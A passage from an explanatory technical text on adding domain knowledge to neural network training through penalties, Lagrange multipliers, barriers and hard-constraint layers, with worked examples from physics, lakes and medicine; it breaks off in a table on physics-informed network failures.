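The best-known models of this kind are physics-informed neural networks, which Raissi, Perdikaris and Karniadakis (2017) introduced in *Physics Informed Deep Learning (Part I)*. One of their examples is Burgers' equation, a simplified description of fluid flow along a line:

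∂u/∂t + u ∂u/∂x − (0.01/π) ∂²u/∂x² = 0

Here u is the velocity at position x and time t. The solution develops a sharp front, which is hard to resolve with standard numerical methods. The data term was the mean squared error at 100 random points where the velocity was known, at the start or at the two ends of the line. The knowledge term was the mean squared residual at 10,000 evaluation points, called collocation points, spread over the whole range of positions and times. Raissi and colleagues added the two terms together, so the knowledge weight was effectively 1.

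The collocation points were chosen by Latin hypercube sampling. This method divides the range of each input into as many equal slices as there are points, then places the points at random so that every slice contains exactly one. It covers each range more evenly than plain random sampling.

The trained network differed from the exact solution by 0.067%. The error was usually larger with fewer collocation points, but it didn't fall steadily as points were added. It was 6.6% with 2,000 points, 27% with 4,000, 0.07% with 7,000 and 0.22% with 8,000, so these figures give only a rough idea of how many points a problem needs. Raissi and colleagues expected the number of points to become a serious bottleneck in problems with many dimensions. They also had no guarantee that training would find the best solution, and later work has shown that training can fail even when the equation is correct.

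The same penalty can estimate unknown constants in an equation. *Physics Informed Deep Learning (Part II)* (2017) treated the two coefficients of Burgers' equation as extra parameters and trained them along with the network. It used 2,000 measurements and computed the residual at the same points. The errors in the coefficients were 0.1% and 0.5% with clean data, and 0.1% and 6.4% with 10% noise. In the drug example, this method would learn a patient's k from a few blood samples.

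They then applied the method to fluid flowing past a cylinder. From velocity measurements alone, the network recovered the pressure field up to an unknown constant. The model also enforced conservation of mass as a hard constraint. The network produced a function whose derivatives gave the two velocity components in a form that always conserved mass, so only the remaining equations needed a penalty.

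Medicine has equations of this type too. Mao, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Knowledge-Informed Machine Learning for Cancer Diagnosis and Prognosis*, describe one for glioblastoma, a brain cancer:

∂c/∂t = ∇·(D∇c) + ρc(1 − c/K)

The concentration of tumour cells, c, changes as cells spread into nearby tissue at a rate set by D and multiply at a rate set by ρ. Multiplication slows as c approaches K, the highest concentration the tissue can hold. The residual is the left side of the equation minus the right. Unlike Burgers' equation, this one is a simplification of the biology, so a low residual shows only that a prediction agrees with the simplified model.

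### Ranges and trends

The standard penalty for an inequality s ≤ t is the hinge max(s − t, 0), which DL2 also uses. Blood oxygen saturation can't exceed 100%, for example, so the penalty for a prediction y is max(0, y − 100). If y must lie between a and b, the penalty is max(0, a − y) + max(0, y − b).

Some researchers square the hinge, which changes the prediction that minimizes the loss. Suppose a faulty sensor gives a label of 103% when the limit is 100%. With a squared-error data term and a plain hinge, the loss for a prediction y is (y − 103)² + λ max(0, y − 100). Its minimum is at 101 when λ = 4, and at exactly 100 when λ is 6 or more. With a squared hinge and λ = 6, the minimum is at 100.43. A larger λ moves it closer to 100, but it never reaches 100 because the slope of a squared hinge shrinks to zero at the limit.

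A trend such as "risk never falls as blood pressure rises" is an inequality between two predictions. We can copy a patient's record x, raise the blood pressure in the copy to get x′, and penalise max(0, f(x) − f(x′)), where f is the predicted risk. We can also penalise a negative derivative with max(0, −∂f/∂b), where b is blood pressure. Both penalties are zero for a model whose output doesn't depend on blood pressure.

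### Temperature in lakes

Karpatne, Watkins and colleagues (2017), in *Physics-guided Neural Networks (PGNN)*, used a trend penalty to predict water temperature at different depths in two American lakes. (A later version of the paper lists Daw as the first author.) The knowledge is the rule from the earlier lake example, that deeper water is at least as dense as the water above it. Since the network predicts temperature, a known formula first converts each prediction Y, in degrees Celsius, to a density:

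density = 1000 × [1 − (Y + 288.9414)(Y − 3.9863)² / (508929.2 × (Y + 68.12963))]

If the network predicts 20 °C at one depth and 22 °C half a metre below, the densities are 998.23 and 997.80 kilograms per cubic metre, and the penalty is the difference, 0.43. Water is densest at about 4 °C, so in winter, water at 1 °C can float above water at 4 °C. The density rule allows this, but a simpler rule that deeper water must be colder would penalize it. A drawback of converting temperature to density is that density hardly changes near 4 °C, so the penalty has almost no slope there.

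The data term used 3,000 temperature measurements per lake. The penalty averaged the hinge over a grid with a point every half metre for each day from 1980 to the start of 2016, which gave 299,796 unlabelled points for Lake Mille Lacs and 662,781 for Lake Mendota. Karpatne and colleagues set the knowledge weight from the spread of the temperatures and densities, rather than tuning it, to put the two terms on a similar scale.

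Their network also got physical information from one of its inputs, the temperature predicted by a conventional lake simulation. To separate the effect of this input from that of the penalty, they trained a control network with the input but no penalty. On Lake Mendota, the typical error on test data was 2.77 °C for the simulation, 2.07 for an ordinary network, 1.93 for the control and 1.79 for the full model. Adding the simulated input therefore reduced the error by 0.14 °C, and adding the penalty reduced it by another 0.14 °C. On Lake Mille Lacs, the error was 1.69 °C for the simulation, 1.18 for the ordinary network and 0.73 for the full model.

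The effect on consistency was much larger. On Lake Mille Lacs, the ordinary network broke the density rule somewhere in the lake on about 73% of days and the control on about 72%, while the full model almost never did. But Karpatne and colleagues counted violations on the same grid they had used for the penalty, so this result shows that training reduced the penalty and doesn't test whether the rule would hold on new days.

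With smaller training sets of 1,250 or 1,500 measurements, the full model had the lowest error of all the methods. With 800, the smallest set, its error was about the same as the control's, so the penalty no longer improved accuracy, although it still prevented violations.

A follow-up, *Physics Guided Recurrent Neural Networks For Modeling Dynamical Systems* (2018), used networks that process a sequence of days and added the energy constraint that the change in a lake's average temperature must match the heat it gains or loses. On Lake Mendota, the physics-guided version reduced the error from 1.60 to 1.48 °C and the average rate of density violations from 0.20 to 0.07. Because a penalty still allows violations, *Physics-Guided Architecture (PGA) of Neural Networks for Quantifying Uncertainty* (2019) built the density rule into the network's design instead.

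### Published effect sizes

A trend gives the direction of an effect but not its size. In epidemiology, the size is often available from meta-analyses, which combine the results of many studies into one estimate called a pooled effect size. Guimbaud, Plantevit and colleagues (2025), in *SEANN*, describe a network that takes these estimates as its prior knowledge. Its loss has one knowledge term for each published effect:

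L = λ₀ L_pred + Σᵢ λᵢ L_meta(vᵢ)

L_pred is the data term, and vᵢ is the published effect of input i. To compute L_meta, the software copies each person's record, changes input i by an amount h, and compares the change in the prediction with the change that vᵢ implies. If vᵢ is a regression coefficient, which is the expected change in the outcome for each unit of the input, the penalty is

L_meta = average over people of [ f(x with xᵢ + h) − f(x) − vᵢh ]²

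Suppose the published coefficient for eating fish is −2. If one more unit of fish lowers the network's prediction from 4 to 3.5, the prediction changes by −0.5 instead of −2, and the penalty is the square of the difference, 1.5² = 2.25.

Many medical studies report an odds ratio instead, the factor by which the odds of a disease (its probability divided by the probability of not having it) are multiplied for each extra unit of exposure. Suppose the odds ratio is 2, and the network predicts a risk of 0.25 for a person, and 0.20 for the same person with one unit less exposure. The risk of 0.20 corresponds to odds of 0.20 / 0.80 = 0.25. Doubling these odds gives 0.5, which corresponds to a risk of 0.333. The network predicted 0.25, so the penalty is (0.333 − 0.25)² = 0.007. Guimbaud and colleagues warn that the odds-ratio penalty can be numerically unstable in training. They also give a version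 for risk ratios, which multiply the risk itself.

This penalty is stricter than a hinge because it is zero only if the effect has exactly the published size for everyone. It therefore discourages the network from learning that an exposure harms some people more than others.

The weight λ on each loss term can be tuned or based on the amount of evidence behind that term. With the evidence-based method, each λ is proportional to the logarithm of a sample size, and the sample size for the training data is the number of people times the number of variables. With training data on 600 people and four variables, and one meta-analysis of 100,000 people, the data term gets a weight of 0.40 and the knowledge term 0.60.

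Guimbaud and colleagues tested SEANN on simulated data in which mercury and stress affect the risk of a disease and fish lowers it. Mercury raises the risk, but people who eat more fish also take in more mercury, so the two inputs have a correlation of 0.8. In one experiment, they deleted some input values at random and replaced each with the variable's average. The table compares SEANN with the same network without the knowledge terms. AUC is the chance that a model ranks a random person with the disease above a random person without it. The distance measures how far the relationships the model learned are from the true ones, so lower is better.

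| Values missing | AUC, ordinary | AUC, SEANN | Distance, ordinary | Distance, SEANN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.999 | 0.998 | 0.083 | 0.137 |
| 25% | 0.930 | 0.975 | 0.262 | 0.176 |
| 50% | 0.915 | 0.950 | 0.318 | 0.204 |

The knowledge helped on both measures when values were missing, but with complete data it didn't help, and the learned relationships were slightly worse. However, the "published" effects in this test were the exact numbers used to generate the data, and real meta-analyses are never that accurate.

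In a second experiment, which predicted a numerical outcome, they added noise to the fish variable and supplied only the effect of fish. The distance fell from 1.11 to 0.04 for fish and from 1.02 to 0.53 for mercury. Fixing the effect of fish made it easier to estimate the effect of mercury, a correlated input. The distances for the uncorrelated inputs barely changed.

A third experiment left fish out of the data. The true coefficients were 1 for mercury and −2 for fish, so analysing mercury alone gives a coefficient of about 1 + 0.8 × (−2) = −0.6. The ordinary network wrongly learned a protective effect for mercury. SEANN had two copies of the mercury variable, one constrained to the published effect and the other free to absorb the influence of the missing fish, and it learned the correct effect on the constrained copy.

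Using published effects carries a risk because Guimbaud and colleagues allow coefficients from studies that looked at only one variable. By the same arithmetic, a study of mercury that hadn't adjusted for fish would report a coefficient of about −0.6, and SEANN would then push the network towards the wrong sign.

*An informed machine learning based environmental risk score for hypertension*, by Guimbaud, Calabre and colleagues, tested the method on real data from 18,337 adults in Catalonia, with 53 environmental factors and 11 pooled effect sizes. The AUC was about 0.7 with and without the prior knowledge. With SEANN, the learned relationships were on average six times closer to those in the literature, but for the 11 informed factors this is largely what the penalty trains the network to do. The relationships for some factors without a knowledge term also moved towards the direction earlier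 studies had found, which is stronger evidence for the method.

### Knowledge about an average

Some knowledge concerns an average over a model's predictions. Ganchev, Graça and colleagues (2010), in *Posterior Regularization for Structured Latent Variable Models*, give the example of a model that labels each word in a sentence as a noun, a verb and so on. Nearly every sentence has a verb, so the expected number of verbs per sentence should be at least one, even in unlabelled text.

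Suppose a sentence has three words, and the model gives them probabilities of 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1 of being verbs. The expected number is 0.6, which is too low. Posterior regularisation finds the set of predictions q that satisfies the requirement while staying as close as possible to the model's own predictions p. It measures closeness by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when two distributions are equal and grows as they separate. This step is called a projection, and its solution has a simple form:

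q(y) ∝ p(y) × exp(−μ φ(y))

Here y is a complete labelling of the sentence, φ(y) is minus the number of verbs in y, and μ is just large enough to meet the requirement. If the model treats the three words independently, the projection multiplies each word's odds of being a verb by about 2.08. The probabilities become 0.47, 0.34 and 0.19, which add up to one.

The KL divergence between q and p, here about 0.15, is the knowledge penalty. Training alternates between projecting the predictions and adjusting the parameters to bring the model closer to the projection. Ganchev and colleagues proved that no round can make the overall objective worse. The requirement holds only on average. In the example, the chance that the sentence has no verb falls from 50% to 28%, whereas a penalty on the rule "at least one word is a verb" would keep pushing it towards zero. But the average requirement keeps the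 computation manageable for models in which the exact rule would require too much.

### Distilling a rule into a network

*Harnessing Deep Neural Networks with Logic Rules* (Hu, Ma and colleagues, 2016) adapted this projection to neural networks. The method was tested mainly on classifying sentences from film reviews as positive or negative, using the rule that a sentence of the form "A but B" has the same sentiment as B. The projection multiplies the probability of each answer by exp(−6(1 − r)), where r is the truth value of the rule under that answer, then rescales the results so they add up to one.

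Suppose the network gives "slow but moving" a 0.4 probability of being positive and "moving" alone a probability of 0.9. In the paper's version of fuzzy logic, r is (1 + 0.9)/2 = 0.95 if the answer is "positive" and (2 − 0.9)/2 = 0.55 if it is "negative". The projection then raises the probability of "positive" for the full phrase from 0.4 to 0.88.

The projected predictions served as the teacher, and the network itself was the student. The student's loss combined the usual loss on the labels with a loss for departing from the teacher's predictions, and the weight on the second loss grew during training. Training one model on another's predictions is called distillation. After training, a user can predict with the student alone, which doesn't need the rule, or also apply the projection to its prediction for each new sentence.

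On a standard set of film reviews, the original network was 87.2% accurate, the student 88.8% and the projected version 89.3%. A network trained with a simple penalty for the difference between its predictions for the whole sentence and for B reached 87.5%. The second task was finding names of people and organisations in text. There, rules about valid label sequences raised the score from 89.55 to only 89.80 for the student, but to 91.11 with the final projection.

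Krishna, Jyothi and Iyyer (2018), in *Revisiting the Importance of Encoding Logic Rules in Sentiment Classification*, found that the accuracy of the original network depended heavily on its random starting weights. Over 100 runs on labels for whole sentences, it ranged from 83.5% to 87.2%. They therefore repeated the experiment of Hu and colleagues with the original code and averaged 100 runs for each method:

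| Method | All sentences | "A but B" sentences |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 87.66% | 80.25% |
| Distillation | 87.97% | 82.17% |
| Final projection only | 88.73% | 89.56% |
| Distillation and final projection | 88.77% | 89.13% |

Almost all the improvement came from the projection, which applies the rule to the finished model's output. Distillation, the part that resembles a loss penalty, added about 0.3 points on its own and almost nothing when combined with the projection.

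Krishna and colleagues also gave the network better word representations from ELMo, a language model trained on millions of sentences. With only whole-sentence labels and no rule, ELMo raised accuracy from 85.98% to 88.89% overall and from 78.69% to 86.51% on the "A but B" sentences. Then adding the projection raised overall accuracy by only another 0.07 points, which was not statistically significant.

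## How should knowledge be weighed against data?

The knowledge weight λ matters little if one model can both fit the labels and respect the knowledge, but otherwise it determines the compromise between them. Suppose a label is 7, a rule implies 5, and the loss for a prediction y is (y − 7)² + λ(y − 5)². The minimum is at y = (7 + 5λ)/(1 + λ), which is 7 when λ is 0, 6 when λ is 1 and 5.2 when λ is 9. As λ grows further, the prediction approaches 5. Márquez-Neila, Salzmann and Fua (2017) describe the same two extremes in *Imposing Hard Constraints on Deep Networks*: a constraint has no effect on training if its weight is too small, and overrides everything else, including the labels, if its weight is too large.

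The right value of λ depends on the units of both terms, so no single value works in general. In the lake example, expressing density in grams per cubic centimetre instead of kilograms per cubic metre makes the penalty 1,000 times smaller, so λ must be 1,000 times larger to have the same effect.

### Choosing λ by search

The usual way to choose λ is to train one model for each of several values and compare them on a validation set of labelled examples kept out of training. This takes a lot of computation, and Flinkow and colleagues concluded that the search in their 2023 comparison of logics would not be feasible in real applications. They couldn't save time with shorter training runs, because the best λ in a short run was not always the best in a long one. Accuracy and rule satisfaction also rose and fell irregularly as λ increased, so results for two values were little help in predicting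 results for the values between them.

A more serious problem is that the validation score often measures only accuracy. Flinkow and colleagues also scored rule satisfaction, and in 21 of their 23 combinations of logic and dataset, the chosen model was less accurate than one trained without rules. In those 21 cases, a search on accuracy alone would have ranked λ = 0, which ignores the rules, above the chosen value.

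*Controlling Neural Networks with Rule Representations* (Seo, Arık and colleagues, 2021) reports the same problem with a law of physics. It trains networks to predict the motion of a double pendulum with friction, whose energy can only fall. Its method, DeepCTRL, has one subnetwork for the data and another for the rule. Training mixes the two in random proportions, and the user can then set the rule's share, α, without retraining. On the validation set, the α with the smallest error gave predictions that obeyed the energy law only about 60% of the time.

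Checking rule satisfaction during validation helps, but the result may not carry over to new data. When Seo and colleagues picked the settings that gave over 90% rule satisfaction on the validation set, satisfaction on the test set was 80.2% for DeepCTRL and 71.6% for an ordinary penalty with a fixed λ.

### Changing λ during training

Some researchers raise λ during training, as Hu and colleagues did, or keep it at zero at first, as Diligenti and colleagues did. This lets the model learn roughly what its outputs mean before the rules start to affect them, but they still have to choose the final weight.

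Adaptive weighting sets λ from the gradients. If the data term's gradient has length 2 and the knowledge term's has length 0.1, then λ = 20 gives them equal influence on the next step. GradNorm adjusts the weights throughout training so that no term dominates because of its scale. *A Hybrid Virtual Element Method and Deep Learning Approach* (2025) applies it to the bending of beams. Flinkow and colleagues used a rule similar to GradNorm in their 2026 comparison, to give the knowledge term about the same influence whichever logic produced it. Seo and colleagues used a simpler method, rescaling the terms once by their values at the start of training.

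These methods solve the problem of units, and they can help with the gradient imbalance that often spoils the training of physics-informed networks. But they don't account for how reliable the knowledge is or how much violation is acceptable, so a law of physics and a rough rule of thumb would get the same influence.

### The case against fixed weights

Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025), in *Position*, argue that a fixed penalty weight is usually the wrong choice when a requirement is non-negotiable. They propose that the user state a constraint level, such as at most 50% of the network's weights being active, and use a method that aims for that level. They argue that a fixed penalty weight may be unable to produce the right answer, that finding a good one takes a lot of work, and that using one makes it easy to relax a requirement without anyone noticing.

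They illustrate the first argument with a problem in one variable. Minimise cos x for x between 0 and π/2, subject to sin x ≤ 0.5. Over this range, cos x falls as x rises, so the answer is the largest x that the constraint allows. That is π/6, where sin x is exactly 0.5 and cos x is 0.866. With a fixed weight, the problem becomes minimising cos x + λ sin x:

| λ | Value at x = 0 | Value at x = π/6 | Value at x = π/2 |
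|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 1.116 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 1 | 1.366 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | 1.866 | 2 |

The correct answer never minimizes cos x + λ sin x. The second derivative, −cos x − λ sin x, is negative throughout the range, so the lowest point is always at an end. If λ is below 1, the minimum is at π/2, where sin x is twice the limit. If λ is above 1, the minimum is at 0, which satisfies the constraint but gives the worst possible value of cos x. If λ equals 1, the two ends have the same value.

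This failure can't happen when any equality constraints are linear and the objective and the constraint function are both convex, meaning that they curve upwards like a bowl. Some fixed weight then gives the right answer, although the user has to find it. But the loss of a neural network is not convex in its parameters.

However, the example penalises sin x itself, even where sin x is below 0.5. Most knowledge penalties in the earlier sections penalise only the violation, which changes the result considerably here. The function cos x + λ max(0, sin x − 0.5) has its minimum at π/6 for every λ above √3, or about 1.73. With λ = 2, its values at the three points in the table are 1, 0.866 and 1. Ramirez and colleagues say that their criticism does not cover classical methods that penalise violations. So the example counts against adding a quantity to the loss when the aim is to keep it below a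 limit, and much less against penalising only violations, as the lake density penalty does.

Penalising only the violation still doesn't guarantee that training reaches the answer. With λ = 2, gradient descent from any x above about 1.11 moves to π/2 and stays there, because cos x falls faster than the penalty rises. A squared hinge also leaves the minimum slightly beyond the limit, as in the oxygen saturation example.

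A penalty can also give nearly the same solution as a constraint. At the solution, the correct weight equals the rate at which the data term would fall if the constraint were loosened, so it is small when the labels already nearly satisfy the constraint. *Lagrange multipliers in Maximum likelihood estimations and Least squares problems with Constraints* (2026) shows that the two solutions can then be close, and gives this as a reason why penalties often work well.

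### How expensive is tuning?

In one experiment, Ramirez and colleagues trained a network to recognise handwritten digits with at most half of its weights active. They searched for a fixed penalty weight that would meet this limit by repeatedly halving an interval on a logarithmic scale. Penalty weights of 0.001 and 1 left 84.5% and 25.3% of the network active. After five more runs, a penalty weight of 0.221 left 50.5% active, within their tolerance of one percentage point.

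It took seven runs to get close to 50%, which shows how hard it is to reach a chosen level. But the experiment doesn't show that overshooting the level did any harm. The run with 25.3% had already met the requirement, and training accuracy was between 99.96% and 100% in all seven runs.

In a second experiment, a simple classifier had to separate 400 points, half in each class, while giving class 0 an average probability of at least 70%. This requirement conflicts with the labels, so meeting it must lower accuracy. Ramirez and colleagues tried 20 values as fixed weights, then the same 20 as step sizes for a method that adjusts the weight during training.

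| Method | Average probability of class 0 | Training accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed weight 0.46 | 51.1% | 99.75% |
| Fixed weight 1 | 54.2% | 99.5% |
| Fixed weight 2.15 | 75.0% | 74.0% |
| Fixed weight 4.6 | 88.9% | 50.25% |
| Adjusted weight, 15 of 20 step sizes | 70% | 84.25% |

None of the fixed weights gave a result near 70%. The adjusted weight did, except at the five smallest step sizes, where it changed too slowly, and it settled at about 1.83. Ramirez and colleagues acknowledge that a finer search between 1 and 2.15 might well have found a suitable fixed weight. The fixed weight also rewarded any increase in the probability of class 0, even beyond 70%. A hinge gives no reward beyond the limit, so it wouldn't have pushed the average to 89%.

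The argument about accountability applies to every kind of fixed penalty. Anyone can check a model against a stated limit, such as "density may be out of order by at most 0.01 kilograms per cubic metre", but not against a penalty weight such as λ = 5. In an example from Ramirez and colleagues, a classifier should treat two groups equally. A developer can lower the weight on fairness to gain accuracy, describe this as tuning, and never report the resulting gap between the groups. If the requirement were a stated limit on that gap, raising it from 0 to 3 percentage points would visibly change the requirement.

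### Lagrange multipliers

The method with an adjusted weight treats λ as a Lagrange multiplier. Let D(θ) be the data term, V(θ) the quantity to be limited and ε the constraint level. Starting from λ = 0, training repeats two updates:

1. λ ← max(0, λ + η₂ (V(θ) − ε))
2. θ ← θ − η₁ ∇[D(θ) + λV(θ)]

The step sizes η₁ and η₂ are small positive numbers. The first update raises λ when V is above the limit and lowers it, but never below zero, when V is below the limit. The second is an ordinary gradient step with the current λ. If V is 0.3, the limit is 0.1 and η₂ is 0.5, λ rises by 0.1. If V must equal ε exactly, the first update leaves out the "max" so that λ can become negative. Setting η₂ to zero gives a fixed weight again.

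The extra computation is small when there are few constraints. Ramirez and colleagues found that training took 5.2% longer for the 400-point problem and 1.6% longer for the digits. The user still has to choose the step size η₂, but a poor choice mostly makes training slow or unstable, whereas a poor fixed weight changes which solution is best.

The basic algorithm can also fail. On the cosine problem, it either circles around π/6 without settling or stops at one end of the range. Even with the ideal multiplier, λ = 0.577, cos x + λ sin x has a maximum at π/6, so gradient descent moves away from the answer.

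A common remedy is a PI (proportional–integral) controller, which also accounts for how much the violation has changed since the last step. According to *On PI Controllers for Updating Lagrange Multipliers in Constrained Optimization* (2024), the controller raises λ faster when the violation is large and starts to lower it as the model approaches the limit, which prevents overshooting. With strong enough damping of this kind, Ramirez and colleagues got the correct answer to the cosine problem for all eight limits they tried, from 0.1 to 0.8. The damped method is equivalent to the augmented Lagrangian method, which adds a penalty on squared violations. So in this example the multiplier had to be combined with a violation penalty, and the damping strength must also be tuned.

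Earlier experiments with many constraints had poor results. Márquez-Neila and colleagues trained a network to locate 17 body joints in photographs, with six requirements such as equal lengths for the left and right forearms. Their method solved a set of equations for the multipliers at each step. It was no more accurate than training with a penalty, took 10 to 100 times as long on average, and did not fully satisfy the requirements even on the training images. They could enforce only a sample of the constraints at each step, and enforcing some caused violations of others.

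Seo and colleagues also had trouble with a Lagrangian method. On the pendulum, the version that best satisfied the rule in validation obeyed the energy law in only half of its test predictions.

### Barriers

Kervadec, Dolz and colleagues (2019), in *Constrained Deep Networks*, tested several methods for training a network to outline the darker of two equal circles in an image. The network had limits on the region's size and position, but no labels for individual pixels. On a scale from 0 to 1 for overlap with the correct region, the standard Lagrangian method scored 0.005, and a variant that counts only violations scored 0.798. However, the variant's multipliers can never fall. On prostate scans with many competing constraints, it scored 0.000, and one set of its multipliers reached an average of 350 million after 200 passes through the data. Ramirez and colleagues note that a multiplier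 that keeps growing is often a sign that no model can satisfy the constraint.

Ordinary penalties have trouble with competing constraints as well. Once a constraint holds, its penalty and gradient are zero, so nothing stops the next step from breaking it in order to satisfy another. Kervadec and colleagues instead used a barrier, which starts to push before the limit is reached. Let z be the amount by which a quantity exceeds its limit, so that z is negative when the constraint holds. Their barrier is:

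- −(1/t) log(−z) if z ≤ −1/t²
- tz − (1/t) log(1/t²) + 1/t otherwise

With t = 5, the slope is 0.4 when z is −0.5, 2 when z is −0.1, and 5 from z = −0.04 onwards. A standard barrier is infinite at the limit, so training must start from a model that already satisfies every constraint. The straight line in this version removes that requirement. Training gradually raises t, which makes the barrier steeper at the limit and weaker well inside it.

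The barrier scored 0.945 on the circles and 0.813 on the prostate scans, where both the ordinary penalty and the standard Lagrangian method scored 0.000. A network trained with full labels scored 0.880 on the scans. The barrier slowed training by at most 5%, compared with nearly 25% for the Lagrangian methods, which made an extra pass through the data to update many multipliers.

These results are compatible with those of Ramirez and colleagues, whose experiments each had a single constraint on a whole model or dataset, whereas Kervadec and colleagues used several for each image. The evidence for multipliers is therefore stronger when there are a few overall constraints than when there are thousands of constraints on individual predictions.

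Ramirez and colleagues also qualify their case, recommending penalties for soft preferences, ordinary regularisation and quantities with no clear threshold. They accept that a fixed penalty is often good enough, and warn that multipliers, like penalties, cannot guarantee that a prediction on new data will obey a rule.

### Hard enforcement

That guarantee requires building the rule into the model. The simplest way is to add a final step, called a projection, that moves each invalid output to the nearest valid one, so a predicted oxygen saturation of 103% becomes 100%. If the projection has a usable gradient, it can also serve as the network's last layer during training, so the network learns with the projection in place.

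The difficulty depends on the shape of the valid set. *DiffSlack* (2026) describes layers that handle linear equations with a single formula, and others for various convex sets, but general nonlinear constraints are harder. One method for nonlinear constraints learns a mapping between the valid set and a ball, but its guarantee covers only sets that can be stretched into a ball without tearing. *HardNet++* (Goertzen, Alim and colleagues, 2026) instead corrects the output in repeated small steps, treating the constraints as linear at each step. Under certain regularity conditions, this reduces the violation to any tolerance the user chooses.

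Rules with "or" are awkward to enforce because the set of valid outputs can have gaps. *DisjunctiveNet* (Pal and Li, 2026) gives an example in which an output must lie between 0 and 3 or between 7 and 10, and the network predicts 4.5. The nearest valid value is 3. A standard approach is to replace the valid set with its convex hull, the smallest convex set that contains it, but here the hull is everything from 0 to 10, which includes the invalid 4.5.

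DisjunctiveNet avoids this by adding a second coordinate, the distance from the prediction, before it forms the hull. The first range then has its lowest point at (3, 1.5), and the second has its lowest point at (7, 2.5). Minimising the distance over the hull of these two-dimensional sets gives the corner (3, 1.5), which belongs to the first range. Pal and Li proved that this works whenever the solver returns a corner of the hull and the rules do not contradict each other.

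The method handles any rule built from linear inequalities with "and", "or" and "not", including rules that apply only to certain inputs. But the exact version must consider every combination of alternatives from the active rules, and these can grow exponentially in number. A faster version treats each rule separately but loses the guarantee. On a simulated cooling system with seven rules, the exact version took about 29 milliseconds per prediction and the faster one about 25, compared with less than a microsecond for a plain network.

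The exact version satisfied every rule in that test and had a much smaller prediction error than a network trained with a penalty, especially on inputs unlike the training data. However, Pal and Li did not tune each method separately, so a better λ might have narrowed the gap.

*CASPER* (Konathala, Andolfi and Giunchiglia, 2026) offers a faster layer for purely logical rules about categories. It builds on CCN+, an earlier layer that works through the outputs in a fixed order, and changing that order changes the layer. According to *Synthetic Neurosymbolic Task Generation with Controlled Constraint Complexity* (2026), CCN+ rewrites the rules before training so that each output depends only on those before it, and then corrects the predictions one at a time.

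CASPER also works in a fixed order, and changes each set of probabilities just enough to make a permitted class the most likely. If a shape must be yellow and the network gives yellow 0.3 and two other colours 0.5 and 0.2, CASPER raises yellow to 0.405, lowers the 0.5 to 0.395 and leaves the 0.2 unchanged. On maps of 30 × 30 squares, CASPER always produced a valid path. Competing exact methods ran out of time, and approximate ones produced valid paths less than 7% of the time.

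CASPER's outputs always obeyed the rules of Sudoku, but only 66% of its boards were correct. Its projection also blocks part of the gradient, because it makes the corrected probabilities move together. Konathala and colleagues restore the missing part by penalising the distance between the network's output and the corrected output, and that penalty needs its own weight.

| Method | Rules it can express | Guarantee for new predictions | Main cost |
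|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge penalty | Anything with a useful slope | None | Tuning λ |
| Lagrange multiplier | The same | None | Possible instability in training |
| CASPER | Logical rules about categories | Always | Rewriting the rules before training |
| DisjunctiveNet, exact version | Linear inequalities with "and", "or" and "not" | If the rules are consistent | Solving an optimisation problem for each prediction |
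| HardNet++ | Nonlinear equations and inequalities | To a chosen tolerance, under regularity conditions | Repeated corrections for each prediction |

### When the knowledge has exceptions

A hard constraint also enforces a rule in cases where the rule is wrong. Suppose the rule, taken from a medical guideline, is that patients with certain symptoms have a disease, and this is true for 90% of them. A hard constraint would set the predicted probability of disease to 1 for all of them, including the 10% who are healthy.

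A soft constraint can do better, especially with little data. Suppose four such patients have labels and, by chance, only two have the disease. If the model gives them all the same probability, the labels alone lead to p = 0.5. Adding the penalty −λ log p to the average loss gives p = (0.5 + λ)/(1 + λ), which is 0.75 when λ is 1 and the correct 0.9 when λ is 4. With 400 labelled patients, of whom 360 have the disease, the labels alone would give 0.9, and λ = 4 would raise it to 0.98. The best λ therefore depends on both the number of labels and the error in the rule, and statistical theory can make this dependence precise.

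Another option is to loosen the constraint, which suits knowledge that is imprecise rather than wrong for some cases. Bateson, Dolz and colleagues (2021), in *Constrained Domain Adaptation for Image Segmentation*, trained a network to outline spinal discs in one type of scan, using full labels only from another type. For the new scans, they penalised predicted regions whose size fell outside a given range. With ranges of 10% either side of the true size, the overlap score was 80.4%, compared with 46.8% without the size penalty and 84.5% with full labels. Widening the ranges to between 25% and 50% lowered the score by at most six points. In practice the true size is unknown, and when a second network estimated it, the score was 72.3%.

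Some rules hold for only part of the population. Seo and colleagues predicted weekly shop sales using the rule that a higher price never increases sales. The rule reduced the error for products whose sales had clearly fallen when prices rose, but increased it for products with a weaker link between price and sales. The best rule strength α was higher where the link was stronger. When they applied a trained model to products whose sales tended to rise with price, the best α was zero.

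They found a similar pattern in 70,000 patient records, using the rule that higher blood pressure means a higher risk of cardiovascular disease. In a group they built to include many exceptions, any use of the rule increased the error. When they applied the same model to a group in which most patients fitted the rule, the best α was close to 1, and for a more mixed group it was about 0.5. No single λ chosen before training would have suited all three groups.

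Fallible rules can also contradict each other. Pal and Li classified blood cells with rules of the form "if this gene is active, one of these cell types must get a high probability". For some cells, no prediction could satisfy all the active rules. Their method, DisjunctiveNet, left the network's output unchanged for those cells, and they excluded them when measuring rule satisfaction. The rules improved classification when there were few training cells, but with more data the network without rules was the most accurate. Pal and Li recommend their method for rules that experts have checked carefully. A penalty can handle contradictions without a special procedure, because training finds a compromise between the rules and the labels.

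## Why can training fail when the knowledge is correct?

Training with a knowledge penalty can fail even if the knowledge has no exceptions. Gradient descent may never find a model that satisfies it. A model may also satisfy a rule without learning anything from it, or satisfy every rule and match every label while giving its outputs the wrong meanings.

### Physics-informed networks that miss the solution

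Krishnapriyan, Gholami and colleagues (2021), in *Characterizing possible failure modes in physics-informed neural networks*, tested equations with simple exact solutions. One was the convection equation, which describes something carried along at a constant speed β:

∂u/∂t + β ∂u/∂x = 0

The starting values were u = sin x on a loop of length 2π, so the solution is sin(x − βt), the same wave shifted by βt. The loss was the sum of the squared error at the starting time, the squared mismatch where the ends of the loop meet, and the squared residual at random points. The network had four layers of 50 units. Krishnapriyan and colleagues tried a range of learning rates and averaged at least ten runs per setting.

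Training worked for slow waves and failed for faster ones. The table gives the error as a percentage of the size of the solution, so a network that predicted zero everywhere would have an error of 100%.

| β | Ordinary training | Gradual training |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 75.0% | 1.0% |
| 30 | 89.7% | 2.0% |
| 40 | 96.1% | 5.3% |

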